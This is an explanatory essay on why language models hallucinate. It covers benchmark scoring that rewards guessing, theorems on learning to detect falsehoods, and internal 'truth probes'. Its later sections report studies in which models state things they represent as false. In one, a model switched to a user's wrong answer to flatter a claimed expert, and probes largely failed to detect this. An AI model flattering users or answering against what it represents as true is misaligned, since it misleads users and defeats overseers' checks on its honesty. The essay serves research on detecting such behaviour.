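Post-training reduces hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers undo part of the benefit by the way they grade models. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model with even a 5 per cent chance of being right scores higher on average by guessing. Of ten influential tests they reviewed, only WildBench gave any credit for admitting uncertainty, and even it might score "I don't know" below a decent answer containing factual errors.

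Two OpenAI models show the effect on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |

A leaderboard based on correct answers puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers.

The proposed remedy is to deduct points for wrong answers and state the scoring rule in the question. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *L* points and an abstention earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is *q*, answering earns *q* − (1 − *q*)*L* on average, which is above zero only when *q* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*). So an examiner who wants answers only when the model's confidence is above *t* has to set *L* to *t*/(1 − *t*).

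For a threshold of 75 per cent, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 preprint mistakenly gives it as 2.) If a model is 80 per cent confident, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points. At 60 per cent confidence, the expected score is −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. With this penalty, the answers in the table would score about −46 points per 100 questions for GPT-5-mini and −210 for o4-mini, both below the zero a model would score by abstaining on every question.

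Kalai and colleagues also tested a simple way to reduce errors, in which a model answered each question twice and abstained if it judged its two answers inconsistent. For Gemini 3 Pro, this cut wrong answers from about 28% to 9%, but correct answers fell from 71% to 61%, a worse result by the usual measure. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the same method improved the scores of all four models, even with no penalty for errors. When there was no penalty, the model chose the better of its two answers instead of abstaining.

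The proposal is sensible, but it probably blames leaderboards too much. GPT-5-mini declined to answer most of the questions though none of them mentioned a penalty, so a developer can evidently produce a cautious model without any change to the leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely say how certain they want an answer to be.

A penalty for wrong answers affects when the model answers, and somebody needs an answer key to apply it. If the key contains a popular myth, the penalty trains the model to repeat the myth or not answer.

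### Hallucination rates in 2026

At least one prominent test already subtracts points for wrong answers. In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) asked models 6,000 difficult questions on subjects such as law, health and software, without letting them search for anything. They told the models that it was better to abstain than to be wrong. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so a model that abstains every time scores 0. A score of 0 would have ranked fourth among the 36 models they tested in 2025. Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest score, 4.8.

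Scores are now much higher. On Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the current version of the test, Claude Fable 5.2 leads with a net score of 67. If anything, this understates the improvement, since the new version leaves out questions that had become too easy. Memorised answers don't seem to explain the improvement, because when version 1.1 launched in October 2026, models did about equally well on the published questions and the secret ones.

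Fable 5.2 answered 79% of the questions correctly, so its net score of 67 means that it answered about 12% wrongly. It abstained or gave a partly correct answer on the other 9% or so. When it didn't get a question right, it therefore gave a wrong answer more than half the time, compared with about half for Claude 4.1 Opus in 2025. The comparison is rough because the two versions of the test have different questions, but it suggests that the leading score rose mainly because models have learned more facts. They don't seem to have become much better at abstaining when they lack the answer.

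Some models abstain often. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* test reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of wrong answers among all the questions a model didn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, at 4%. However, a model can reach 0% by never answering, and some very small models have low rates. LFM3-1.7B has the third-lowest, at 8%, and MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest on an earlier version of the test.

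Fable 5.2 is the better choice for a user who wants a question answered, because it gets about four in five of these very hard questions right from memory. A user who will act on the answers without checking them might prefer a model that abstains more. Neither model can identify which of its confident answers are wrong.

### What a good predictor has to know

Predicting text well can still require knowledge of its subject. A person who could predict the next line of any physics paper, for example, would have to know a lot of physics.

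*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* illustrates this with medical records. A doctor writes down that a patient had a cough and then a fever. A crude model can guess "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". But what happens next to the patient depends on the disease, so a model that keeps getting better at predicting the notes will eventually have to represent how the disease works. Predicting the notes is harder than writing them, since the doctor only had to record what happened.

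*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* (Scott Alexander, 2026) compares training with evolution. Evolution selected humans for surviving and reproducing, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about reproduction. Similarly, training selects a model for predicting tokens, but this doesn't determine how the model predicts them. Alexander describes research at Anthropic into how Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The model represents features such as the number of characters already in the line by positions on curves in a six-dimensional space, and it compares them by rotating the curves. Nobody designed this method, which arose during training because it predicts line breaks well.

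Prediction also rewards a model for recognising the source of a text. In the small corpus about brains, a model that ignores the source can't get its average loss below 0.50, while a model that can tell novels from textbooks gets it down to about 0.16. It can do this by learning what each source tends to write, without learning which one is right.

A large corpus often contains both a prediction and a report of what happened. Almanacs give the dates of eclipses, and newspapers later describe the eclipses. Horoscopes predict good fortune for everyone born in late July, and later news reports don't bear this out. A model that learned to rely on almanacs and ignore horoscopes would be better at predicting the news. The later reports therefore provide a check on the earlier sources, and training can favour models that keep track of which sources are reliable.

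So a model can learn a great deal about what is true, and perhaps about whom to believe. But pretraining only trains it to use that knowledge to predict text. When the next text is a horoscope, the best predictor writes a horoscope, even if it has learned that astrology is false. Whether anyone can extract the model's knowledge of what is true is a separate question.

The check also works only where somebody recorded the outcome. If a stranger's birthday appears nowhere in the corpus, neither a model of the world nor a model of who is trustworthy helps to determine it.

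### Do models represent propositions at all?

Some critics think the problem is more basic than the training objective. Jakub Mácha, a philosopher at Masaryk University, quotes Steven Pinker's complaint about language models that "there's nothing in there corresponding to a proposition". A proposition is what a sentence claims, so "snow is white" and its French translation express the same one. Only propositions can be true or false. Mácha argues that if a model has only associations between tokens, truth can't constrain what it writes.

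He distinguishes this from the problem of bad sources, which is that developers don't give models a set of claims reliably marked as true, and users can be wrong too. Even if a model were given only true claims, it might still be unable to represent them as true. Bad sources would also remain a problem for a model that could represent propositions. He thinks the failure of representation explains why models fabricate claims that appear nowhere in their training data.

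Mácha's main opponent is the philosopher David Chalmers, who thinks we can find propositions in a model by interpreting it, much as we would interpret a speaker of an unknown language. This approach comes from Donald Davidson and David Lewis. The interpreter looks for the beliefs that make the best sense of what the speaker says and does, and assumes that the speaker is right about most things. Chalmers expects to find the content in the middle layers of the network. Mácha objects that Chalmers plays down how often models hallucinate, and that post-training leaves the content unstable.

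The first objection has weakened as models have improved. Someone who gets 79% of very hard questions right is easy to interpret as having mostly true beliefs. Getting things wrong isn't evidence against having beliefs, since people who believe the myth about the brain still have a belief, though a false one. *against llm reductionism* adds that experiments have found general algorithms and representations of the world inside language models, but a critic could accept these findings and still ask whether what was found amounts to propositions.

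Mácha proposes building simple propositions into a model's basic vectors, the lists of numbers that currently stand for tokens. This would not overcome the limit on rare facts, which applies to any method that learns from the same examples, however it stores them. For example, a list of propositions would still lack a birthday that nobody wrote down.

It might help with citations, though. Authors and journals mention most published papers many times, so facts that appear only once can't be the main cause of invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the problem may be how models store what they learn, and note that a plain database of titles built from the same training data would be more reliable than a neural network.

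## Could a system learn the difference from examples?

A system can learn to separate true claims from false ones if it gets enough correctly labelled examples of both. Examples of true claims alone often aren't enough, no matter how many it gets. In 2025, Karbasi and colleagues proved a version of each result for a detector that has to determine whether a language model ever produces falsehoods.

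### The learning game

The proofs use a game that E. Mark Gold introduced in 1967 to study how a learner could work out a language from example sentences. In the version for hallucinations, each possible world is represented by the set of statements that would be true in it. The learner has a list of possible worlds, which may be infinite. An adversary secretly picks one of them as the actual world and shows the learner true statements one at a time. The adversary chooses the order and may repeat statements, but must eventually show every true statement.

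The learner also judges a language model, which the game treats as the set of statements it could produce. After each example, the learner says whether all of those statements are true. It succeeds if its answers are all correct from some point on, although nobody tells it when it has reached that point. Gold called this learning "in the limit".

Karbasi and colleagues let the learner look up whether a given statement is true in a given world on the list. The lookup is an oracle in Turing's sense, and no program could replace it if the list included the world of true arithmetic.

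The task is easy for some lists. Suppose the statements are numbered, and in each possible world the true ones are the multiples of some number. After seeing 12, 18 and 30, the learner guesses their greatest common divisor, 6. Later examples can lower the guess but never raise it, and it will be right by the time the adversary shows the number whose multiples are true. The learner can then check the statements one by one and object if the model could produce one that isn't a multiple of its guess.

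### True examples alone

Karbasi and colleagues' first theorem is that a detector can succeed with true examples alone if and only if a learner could identify the actual world from those examples. One half of the proof uses the method just described, identifying the world and then checking the model against it.

For the other half, suppose there is a working detector. The learner can use it to test each candidate world by treating that world as a model that produces exactly the statements true in it. If a candidate lacks some true statement, the learner discards the candidate when that statement appears among the examples. If a candidate contains every true statement plus some falsehoods, no example will conflict with it, but the detector will eventually flag it. The learner guesses the first candidate on the list that passes both tests, and this guess eventually settles on the actual world.

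Dana Angluin worked out in 1980 when identification is possible. Each world on the list needs a "tell-tale", a finite set of its true statements that no smaller world on the list contains in full. A world is smaller if its true statements are only some of the first world's. Without a tell-tale, the learner can never rule out that the actual world is a smaller one.

This can happen with very simple worlds. Let statement *n* be "this machine will run for at least *n* days". If the machine runs for exactly three days, statements 1, 2 and 3 are true and the rest are false. The possible worlds are {1}, {1, 2}, {1, 2, 3} and so on, plus one in which the machine runs forever and every statement is true. The model under test produces all the statements, so it is right only if the machine runs forever.

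The adversary shows statement 1 over and over until the detector objects to the model. It then repeats statement 2 until the detector objects again, then statement 3, and so on. There are two ways this can go:

- At some number *n*, the detector never objects again. The adversary then repeats *n* for ever, the actual world is {1, …, *n*}, and the detector has permanently accepted a model that produces falsehoods.
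- The detector objects at every stage. Every number then appears, so the machine runs for ever and the model is right, but the detector keeps objecting to it.

The detector fails either way. More computing power wouldn't help, since the argument assumes nothing about how the detector works. The detector lacks information, because any finite collection of true statements about the machine is compatible with a later breakdown.

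The result depends on the list of possible worlds. If we knew that the machine must break down some day, the detector could assume that the largest number so far was the last, and it would eventually be right. Background knowledge can therefore make an otherwise impossible problem easy. Nobody has written down a list of possible worlds for medicine or history, so we can't tell from the theorem whether a detector trained on true statements about those subjects would fail. The theorem does show that a learner can't use true examples to discover that its model accepts too many claims as true, unless it has some other reason to rule out the extra claims.

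Producing new true statements is easier than judging whether a given statement is true. Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan proved in *Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) that a learner can always learn to produce them from true examples, as long as every possible world contains infinitely many truths. Suppose we add to the machine example infinitely many statements that are true in every world, such as correct sums. A system could keep producing new sums without finding out whether the machine stops, so its statements would be true but useless to anyone who wanted to know about the machine.

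### Adding labelled falsehoods

Karbasi and colleagues' second theorem changes one rule by requiring the adversary to show every statement, true or false, with a correct label. A detector can then succeed for every list of possible worlds. It rejects the model if the model could produce any statement that has appeared with the label "false", and otherwise accepts it. It never rejects a truthful model, and it eventually rejects any model that could produce a falsehood, because that falsehood will sooner or later appear with its label.

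In the machine example, one labelled falsehood is enough. If "this machine will run for at least 4 days" is labelled false, the detector can infer that the machine stops and that the model is wrong.

Karbasi and colleagues see the theorem as support for training models on human feedback. It helps explain why examples of errors matter, and the "Is it valid?" quiz in Kalai and colleagues' proof also included known errors. But this detector only compares the model with an answer key. It doesn't use the list of possible worlds, and it can't detect a falsehood until the key includes it. If the first falsehood the model could produce is the millionth item in the key, the detector will wrongly accept the model 999,999 times, and the theorem puts no limit on how long this can last.

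Gold showed that a learner can identify any world on a countable list from a fully labelled stream, a result that *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates as a theorem. The learner guesses the first world on the list that agrees with every label so far. Each wrong world ahead of the actual one disagrees with some label, so the learner eventually discards them all. From then on, it classifies statements correctly before seeing their labels, which the simple detector can't do. However, it can never confirm that it has reached this stage, and the method works only if the actual world is on the list.

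The labels have to cover the right falsehoods too. In the machine example, learning that 2 + 2 = 5 is false wouldn't help, because it is false in every possible world. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) studied a related game in which a learner sees examples of a language and of harmful text, and must identify the part of the language that isn't harmful. They proved that this can be impossible even though the harmful examples serve as negative ones. Their adversary also works in phases. Whenever the learner reaches the right answer, the adversary reveals another harmful example that makes that answer wrong. They conclude that showing only some of the negative examples doesn't increase the learner's power. This conclusion applies to the worst case, and one well-chosen falsehood was enough in the machine example.

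### A verdict on a whole model

Even a perfect detector of this kind would do little to help someone reading a chatbot's answer. It gives a single result for everything the model could say, so a model with one falsehood among a billion statements gets the same result as one that is always wrong. Every current language model would fail, and the reader would still not know whether the answer was true.

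For future work, Karbasi and colleagues suggest the more useful question of whether a model's density of hallucinations exceeds some threshold. *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026) similarly relaxes the goal for generation, allowing a bounded rate of false outputs instead of none.

If evaluators can sample the model's answers at random, they can estimate its error rate in a finite time. Suppose they check 300 answers and find no falsehoods. If the model were wrong 1 per cent of the time, there would be only about a 5 per cent chance of finding none (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049), so its error rate is probably below 1 per cent. This is a much weaker guarantee than the theorem's, since it covers only the kinds of question in the sample and doesn't establish whether any particular answer is true. But the evaluators can finish the check in a week, though they need 300 correct labels to do it.

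### When some of the labels are wrong

The simple detector can't recover from a mistake in the answer key. If somebody labels a true statement false, the detector will forever flag any truthful model that could produce that statement. It will also never flag a model whose only possible falsehood has been labeled true.

Even if such mistakes are rare, they will probably rule out a truthful model when there are enough labels. Suppose labellers independently reject one true statement in 1,000, and they label 10,000 statements that a truthful model could produce. The model is ruled out unless they accept every statement, and the chance of that is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about one in 22,000.

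A detector could ignore the first statement labelled false, in case the label is wrong, but then it would also accept a model that makes exactly one false statement. Without other information, it can't distinguish a false statement labelled correctly from a true statement labelled incorrectly. Having several people label each statement helps, provided they don't all share the same false belief. Estimating the hallucination rate from a random sample is much less sensitive to labelling errors, since an error rate of one in 1,000 shifts the estimate by at most about 0.1 percentage points on average.

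Karbasi and colleagues left noisy labels as an open problem. Li and colleagues studied errors in the related problem of identification, and one of their examples shows that a single error can make identification impossible. In each possible world, a different statement is false and all the others are true. With a clean stream of true examples, the learner can identify the false statement because it is the only one that never appears. But if the stream may contain one error, the adversary can show every statement once, including the false one. That same stream is possible in every world, so the learner can't tell which statement is false. A detector would fail for the same reason. A model that produces every statement except statement 7 is truthful only in the world where statement 7 is false, and the detector can't tell from the stream whether it is in that world.

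Li and colleagues mainly studied learning from pairs of statements, where the learner is told that one is true and the other false, but not which. In the example with one exception, this works better than a list of truths. Every correct pair must include the false statement, so it keeps appearing, and the learner can identify it despite any finite number of incorrect pairs. But pairs alone can't distinguish a world from its exact opposite, in which every true statement is false and every false one true, so the learner needs some other evidence to tell which world it is in.

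The number of errors must also stay finite. Li and colleagues prove that if it can grow without limit, however slowly, an adversary can make any two worlds indistinguishable from pairs. This holds even if the number of errors among the first *n* pairs grows only like log log *n*, which is about three in the first billion. The adversary can supply pairs that reveal nothing until the rules permit another error. Real datasets have far more errors than this, but nobody arranges them this carefully. Generation is more robust. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (2025) shows that it can tolerate infinitely many errors if their share of the stream shrinks towards zero.

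### Is hallucination inevitable?

Another group of theorems seems to show that no training could make a language model reliable. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli proved the best known of these in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024). They assume that each question has one correct answer, and count a model as hallucinating if there is any question it does not answer correctly.

The proof is like Turing's argument about the halting problem. List the models as *h*₀, *h*₁, *h*₂ and so on, including every stage of each model's training, and list the questions as *s*₀, *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on. Then define the correct answer to *s*₀ as something other than *h*₀'s answer, the correct answer to *s*₁ as something other than *h*₁'s answer, and so on. Every model gets at least one question wrong. To make every model wrong infinitely often, define the correct answer to each *s*ᵢ as something other than the answers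 of all the models from *h*₀ to *h*ᵢ. Then *h*₅, for example, is wrong about *s*₅ and every question after it.

The proof is valid, but it defines the correct answers specifically to contradict the models. Xu and colleagues argue that the result carries over to real models because their formal world is part of the real one, but this doesn't follow. They show that for each model there is some set of correct answers it can't match, but not that the correct answers about geography or case law form such a set. The argument is stronger for questions that no program can decide, since their correct answers don't depend on which models exist.

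Xu and colleagues also state a corollary that a model can't eliminate its own hallucinations, for example by checking its work. They concede that their main theorem doesn't apply to models that get information about the truth from outside their training examples, such as from a database or a search engine, as many chatbots now do. The theorem also doesn't cover a model that never answers, but Xu and colleagues point out that once a model answers any question outside its training data, some possible truth would make that answer wrong. This amounts to the problem of induction, which applies to people as well.

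Later papers have extended the argument. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) proves a version for models that assign probabilities to their answers. It illustrates the limit by asking a model for a grammatical sentence that the model cannot generate. Every model would fail this request, as would any person asked to say a sentence they cannot say. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) uses the same construction to conclude that hallucination is pervasive, which is a much stronger claim than that it occurs infinitely often.

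Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, explain how a model can get infinitely many questions wrong and still rarely give users a wrong answer. Suppose users ask question 1 half the time, question 2 a quarter of the time, question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that gets every question from number 21 onwards wrong would err on only about one in a million of the questions users ask (1/2²⁰).

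Suzuki and colleagues prove that with enough correct training data, a suitable system can make the probability of hallucination as small as anyone likes, whatever the truth is and whatever users tend to ask. The system in their proof memorises the answers in its training data and returns a blank for any question that wasn't there.

This is a good reply to the claim that Turing-style arguments explain why chatbots invent court cases, but it doesn't offer a practical way to stop them from doing so. The memoriser needs an answer for almost every question anyone is likely to ask, and an alphabet of 27 characters allows more than 10²⁸ strings of 20 characters. Suzuki and colleagues show that without assumptions about how language is structured, no method can do much better in the worst case. The proof also assumes correct answers in the training data, so here too somebody has already separated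 the true from the false.

*Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption* (2025) accepts Xu and colleagues' proofs but considers their definitions too restrictive, since a model could avoid many of the supposedly inevitable errors by saying "I don't know". It argues that hallucination is inevitable instead because models have to deal with an open-ended world. This argument seems closer to the problem developers face, though it is not a mathematical proof.

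### What abstention can't fix

A system that always abstains never errs, so the difficult question is how much a system can answer without error. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (Imamura, 2026) uses classical results to show that even some modest demands are impossible to meet.

Take a consistent set of axioms for arithmetic. We might want a program that says yes to every claim the axioms prove and no to every claim they disprove. For all other claims it may say whatever it likes, including "undecided", but it must always stop and give some reply. No such program exists. If there were one, we could use Gödel's technique to construct a sentence S that is equivalent to "the program does not say yes to S". There are two cases:

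- The program says yes to S. The axioms can verify this by following the program's steps, so they disprove S, and the program should have said no.
- The program says no or "undecided". The axioms can verify this too, so they prove S, and the program should have said yes.

Searching through all possible proofs doesn't meet the requirement, because the search never stops on claims the axioms can't settle. If the system abstains after a time limit, it will sometimes abstain on a claim that has a proof. Imamura stresses that this is a worst-case result and doesn't predict how often real models hallucinate. The result also doesn't apply to decidable theories such as Presburger arithmetic.

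## Do language models contain a truth signal that can be read out?

A language model can learn a lot about what is true while learning to predict text, but it can still write false statements when the text calls for them, as in a horoscope. Some researchers therefore study a model's internal activity instead of its output, looking for a signal that separates true statements from false ones. They have found one for simple facts, or more likely several, but these signals often fail on new kinds of statements. Even a perfect readout would show only what the model represents as true, which could be wrong.

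### How a probe works

A language model processes text in layers. In each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token (4,096 numbers in the small model Llama-3.1-8B), which it calculates from the lists in the layer before. A probe is a small classifier that takes one of these lists and returns a number between 0 and 1. Researchers build one in four steps:

1. They collect statements labelled true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Rome is the name of a country".
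2. They run each statement through the model and record its activity at the last token in some layer. Earlier tokens are less useful because the model reads from left to right. Its activity at "The" in "The earth is round" can't reflect the word "round".
3. They adjust the probe until its outputs are close to the labels.
4. They test it on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

The probe's input is the model's activity, not the words of the statement. A linear probe, the simplest kind, multiplies each number in the activity by a weight, adds the results to get a total *z*, and returns 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)). Suppose the activity had only two numbers and the weights were 2 and −1. A statement with activity (1.5, 0.5) would have a total of 2.5, so the probe would return 0.92. A statement with activity (0.5, 2) would have a total of −1, so the probe would return 0.27.

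The weights of a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's internal activations, define a direction in activation space. Researchers call this a truth direction if true statements lie towards one end and false ones towards the other. They prefer simple probes because a large classifier might learn the facts itself instead of finding them in the model.

Many studies score probes by AUROC, which is the chance that a random true statement gets a higher output than a random false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

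### Three early results

In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell described a probe in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. They used 6,084 statements on six subjects, including animals, companies and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, so it couldn't succeed just by learning about one subject.

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) repeated the experiment with a larger model, LLaMA 30b. At the last layer, their probes labelled 72% to 87% of statements correctly on the six original subjects. These figures are slightly inflated because they kept the best of ten probes each time.

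Later in 2023, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark argued that a linear probe is enough to separate true statements from false ones. They found a truth direction by subtracting the model's average activity on false statements from its average activity on true ones, and the direction also worked for other topics and sentence structures.

These methods need labels, so researchers can train them only on claims that people have already sorted. Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed a way around this in 2022. They gave a probe pairs of statements, each consisting of a claim and its negation, and trained it to make the following loss small:

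(1 − *p*⁺ − *p*⁻)² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)²

Here *p*⁺ is the probe's output for the claim and *p*⁻ its output for the negation. The first term is zero when the two sum to one, as the probabilities of a claim and its negation should. A probe could achieve this by always outputting 0.5, so the second term penalises outputs near 0.5. The loss is 0.25 for outputs of 0.5 and 0.5, 0.16 for 0.6 and 0.4, and 0.0001 for 0.99 and 0.01. Training therefore pushes the probe's outputs towards 0 and 1 even if the model is uncertain.

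The loss contains nothing about which claims are true. If a probe swapped its outputs for every claim and its negation, the loss would stay the same, so somebody still has to decide which end of the scale means "true". (Li and colleagues found the same ambiguity in learning from pairs.)

Burns and colleagues reported that their method was often more than 80% accurate, and slightly more accurate than the models' own answers. This suggested that a model could represent a claim as true while writing that it was false. The method did much worse, at 62.1%, on GPT-J, the only model they tested with the same basic design as ChatGPT.

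### The trouble with "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann tested their probes on negated statements, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of these were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%.

| Layer of LLaMA 30b | Scientific facts | Negated facts | Negated facts, after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 82.6% | 40.8% | 52.6% |
| Fourth from last | 82.1% | 37.3% | 56.8% |
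| Eighth from last | 81.0% | 37.3% | 60.1% |

A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored below 20% on the negated facts. These probes scored higher, but still below the 50% expected from guessing. The extra training helped surprisingly little, even though it included the original version of every negated fact and 550 negated statements about companies.

Burns and colleagues' method did no better on simple sentences and their negations. Its accuracy ranged from 50% to 57%, although the loss was very low. At the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.97 for sentences without a negation and 0.04 for sentences with one. The probe had mostly learned to detect the word "not", which is enough to achieve a low loss.

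Later work suggests that better probes can largely overcome this problem. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of Llama-3.1-8B on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". From the fourth layer on, the probes were almost perfect on new statements of the same form. But between layers 4 and 10, their AUROC on negated statements was close to 0, meaning they almost always scored false statements higher than true ones. In the middle layers, the same kind of probe worked well on both forms.

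Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, found that a probe trained and tested on negated statements did as well as one for ordinary statements. They concluded that the earlier probes were at fault, not the models' representations. But the choice of layer can't be the whole explanation, because Levinstein and Herrmann used late layers, where Poulis and colleagues found little trouble. Those two teams also used different models and kinds of probe.

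### What else a probe might find

A probe learns to predict labels, which match the truth only if people labeled the statements correctly. Azaria and Mitchell's data included the statement that humans have five senses, which is at best debatable.

Even with perfect labels, researchers would struggle to tell whether a probe detects truth or a property that usually accompanies it. To label statements correctly, they have to choose uncontroversial ones, and nearly all uncontroversial truths are also widely believed, easy to look up and acceptable to say. A probe that detects whether a claim is commonly believed would score just as well on such a test as one that detects whether it is true. The two probes would differ on disputed or unknown claims, which nobody can label but which people most want a probe for. Levinstein and Herrmann list about a dozen properties that could stand in for truth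 in this way, including "true or asserted in textbooks".

Removing the labels makes the problem worse. Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind proved in 2023 that any yes-or-no feature of the claims can satisfy the consistency condition. For example, a probe could track the beliefs of a character called Alice, who thinks that whales are fish and that Paris is in Italy. It would return 1 for every claim Alice accepts and 0 for its negation, and the reverse for every claim she rejects. Each pair of outputs would sum to one and the loss would be zero, just as for a probe that tracked the truth.

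The proof shows only what the loss allows, and training might still find truth if it were the most prominent feature in a model's activity. So Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. When they added a character's opinion to each prompt, the method often found that opinion instead of the right answer. Adding one of two random words could have a similar effect.

Levinstein and Herrmann point out that even a probe required to obey all the laws of probability could track some property other than truth, such as whether a particular person believes a claim. If that person's opinions are consistent, they will pass every test of consistency, as would the statements in a carefully written novel.

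### Why a model would keep track of truth

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) suggests that models trained to predict text develop a truth signal because false statements tend to appear together. Someone who writes that the moon landing was a hoax is more likely than most to write, in the same text, that the Earth is flat. A model that detects the first falsehood can therefore better predict the second.

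They looked for this clustering in 2,913 news articles. Annotators had marked about 2.1% of the labelled events as certainly not having happened, and two such events appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. This is only indirect evidence, since a journalist who correctly writes that an attack did not happen is making a true claim.

Their main evidence comes from a tiny artificial world. Each training example gives an attribute of one subject and then an attribute of another, such as the capital of France and Churchill's nationality. Either both attributes are correct, with probability ρ, or both are random. If there are many possible attributes, a model that works out which case it is in saves this many bits when it predicts the second attribute:

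−ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The saving is 1 bit if half the examples are correct, but only about 0.08 bits if 99% are correct. Even with 99% correct examples, a one-layer model developed a truth signal. It memorised the correct attributes within about 1,000 batches of training, and a linear probe could separate true examples from false ones after about 7,500 batches.

Ravfogel and colleagues also worked out how the signal arises. The model retrieves the attribute it has stored for the subject and compares it with the one in the text. If the two match, they partly cancel, leaving smaller numbers. A standard step then rescales the whole list of numbers to a fixed size, which turns the difference in size into one that a linear probe can detect.

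Real models are far more complicated, but Llama3-8B behaved as the theory predicts in one respect. It was about four and a half times as likely to give the right answer after two true sentences as after two false ones. Adding the truth direction to its activity tended to make the right answer more likely, even after false sentences.

In this theory, however, "true" means the attribute that appears most often with a subject in training. For the capital of France, the most frequent answer is also the correct one. But if the myth that people use only 10% of their brains appears in the training data more often than its correction, the same mechanism would mark the myth as true.

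### One signal or several

The early papers did not settle whether a model has one truth signal that covers all subjects. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that probes that detect errors in a model's answers transferred only between tasks that needed similar skills.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, argue that general and specialised signals exist side by side. They used Llama-3.3-70B and five kinds of statement: definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts within fiction, and descriptions of behaviour that most people consider right or wrong. A linear probe trained on any one kind worked well on the other four. (Calling the last kind "truth" assumes that widely shared moral judgements are true.)

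The probes failed on sycophantic lying. To collect examples, Ying and colleagues first asked the model science and mathematics questions. They then asked again, adding, for example, that the user had a PhD in mathematics from Berkeley and believed the answer was A. If the model switched to the user's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. Probes trained on ordinary truths had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these cases, hardly better than guessing.

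These probes did equally badly when the prompt told the model to play a dishonest person. In that test a true statement counted as the lie, because the user expected a false one. The probes seem to have tracked neither the literal truth nor the user's expectations, since tracking the first would have given a score close to 0 and tracking the second a score close to 1.

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all the datasets together, it did well on all of them. So a general direction exists, but a researcher who trains only on ordinary facts won't find it. They warn that a new kind of lie might defeat even a broadly trained probe.

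Post-training appears to make sycophancy harder to detect. In the 70-billion-parameter model, a probe trained on ordinary truths scored 0.74 on sycophantic lying before post-training, and a similar probe scored 0.62 afterwards. This drop might help explain why chatbots flatter users more than untuned models do, but it could also be a side effect of whatever makes them flatter.

### Rewording and counting

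Small changes of wording can weaken the signal. Haller and colleagues added typos or stray punctuation to true and false statements, rearranged them to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, or translated them into French and Spanish. They trained new probes on the altered statements, so a low score couldn't be due to a probe having been trained only on clean text.

For Llama 3.1 8B, the probes' AUROC was at least 0.96 on simple statements in their original form, but it fell steadily as the text became less like the model's training data. This decline occurred to some degree in all ten models, and also on questions that the model answered correctly. Translation lowered AUROC especially, even though the translated sentences were no less predictable to the model than the originals.

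Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is brittle. This conclusion may be too strong for large models. Probes on Llama 3.1 70B deteriorated fastest, but when the team asked models directly whether each statement was true, the larger ones held up slightly better. The larger models may still contain the knowledge in a form that a small probe can't easily use.

Probes can fail on statements that require more than recalling a fact. Poulis and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of cities with a claim about each list, for example that exactly two of its five cities were German. The model had no trouble locating single cities, but probes trained on simple facts failed on claims that required counting. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, and even one trained on lists of five scored 0.82. Similarly, probes did well on sums with one operation, but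 a probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

The likely reason is that the model hadn't worked out the answer. It read each statement once, without writing down intermediate results, so there may have been little for a probe to find. A model that first reasons in writing might do better, but Poulis and colleagues didn't test one.

They also found that the truth direction depends on the instructions. When they put the question "Is the following correct?" before a simple factual statement, the direction turned almost at right angles to the earlier one. The question also helped some probes transfer to other kinds of statement. One trained on sums with two operations had transferred poorly to facts about cities, but it scored 0.96 on them when the prompt included instructions to judge the statement. Anyone who trains a probe with one prompt and uses it with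 another therefore needs to test it again.

### True, false or neither

A probe with only two labels has to classify every statement as true or false, even when the model has no information about it. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2026) built a classifier called sAwMIL that can also label a statement "neither". They tested it on 16 open models using statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. For the "neither" class, they wrote statements with invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

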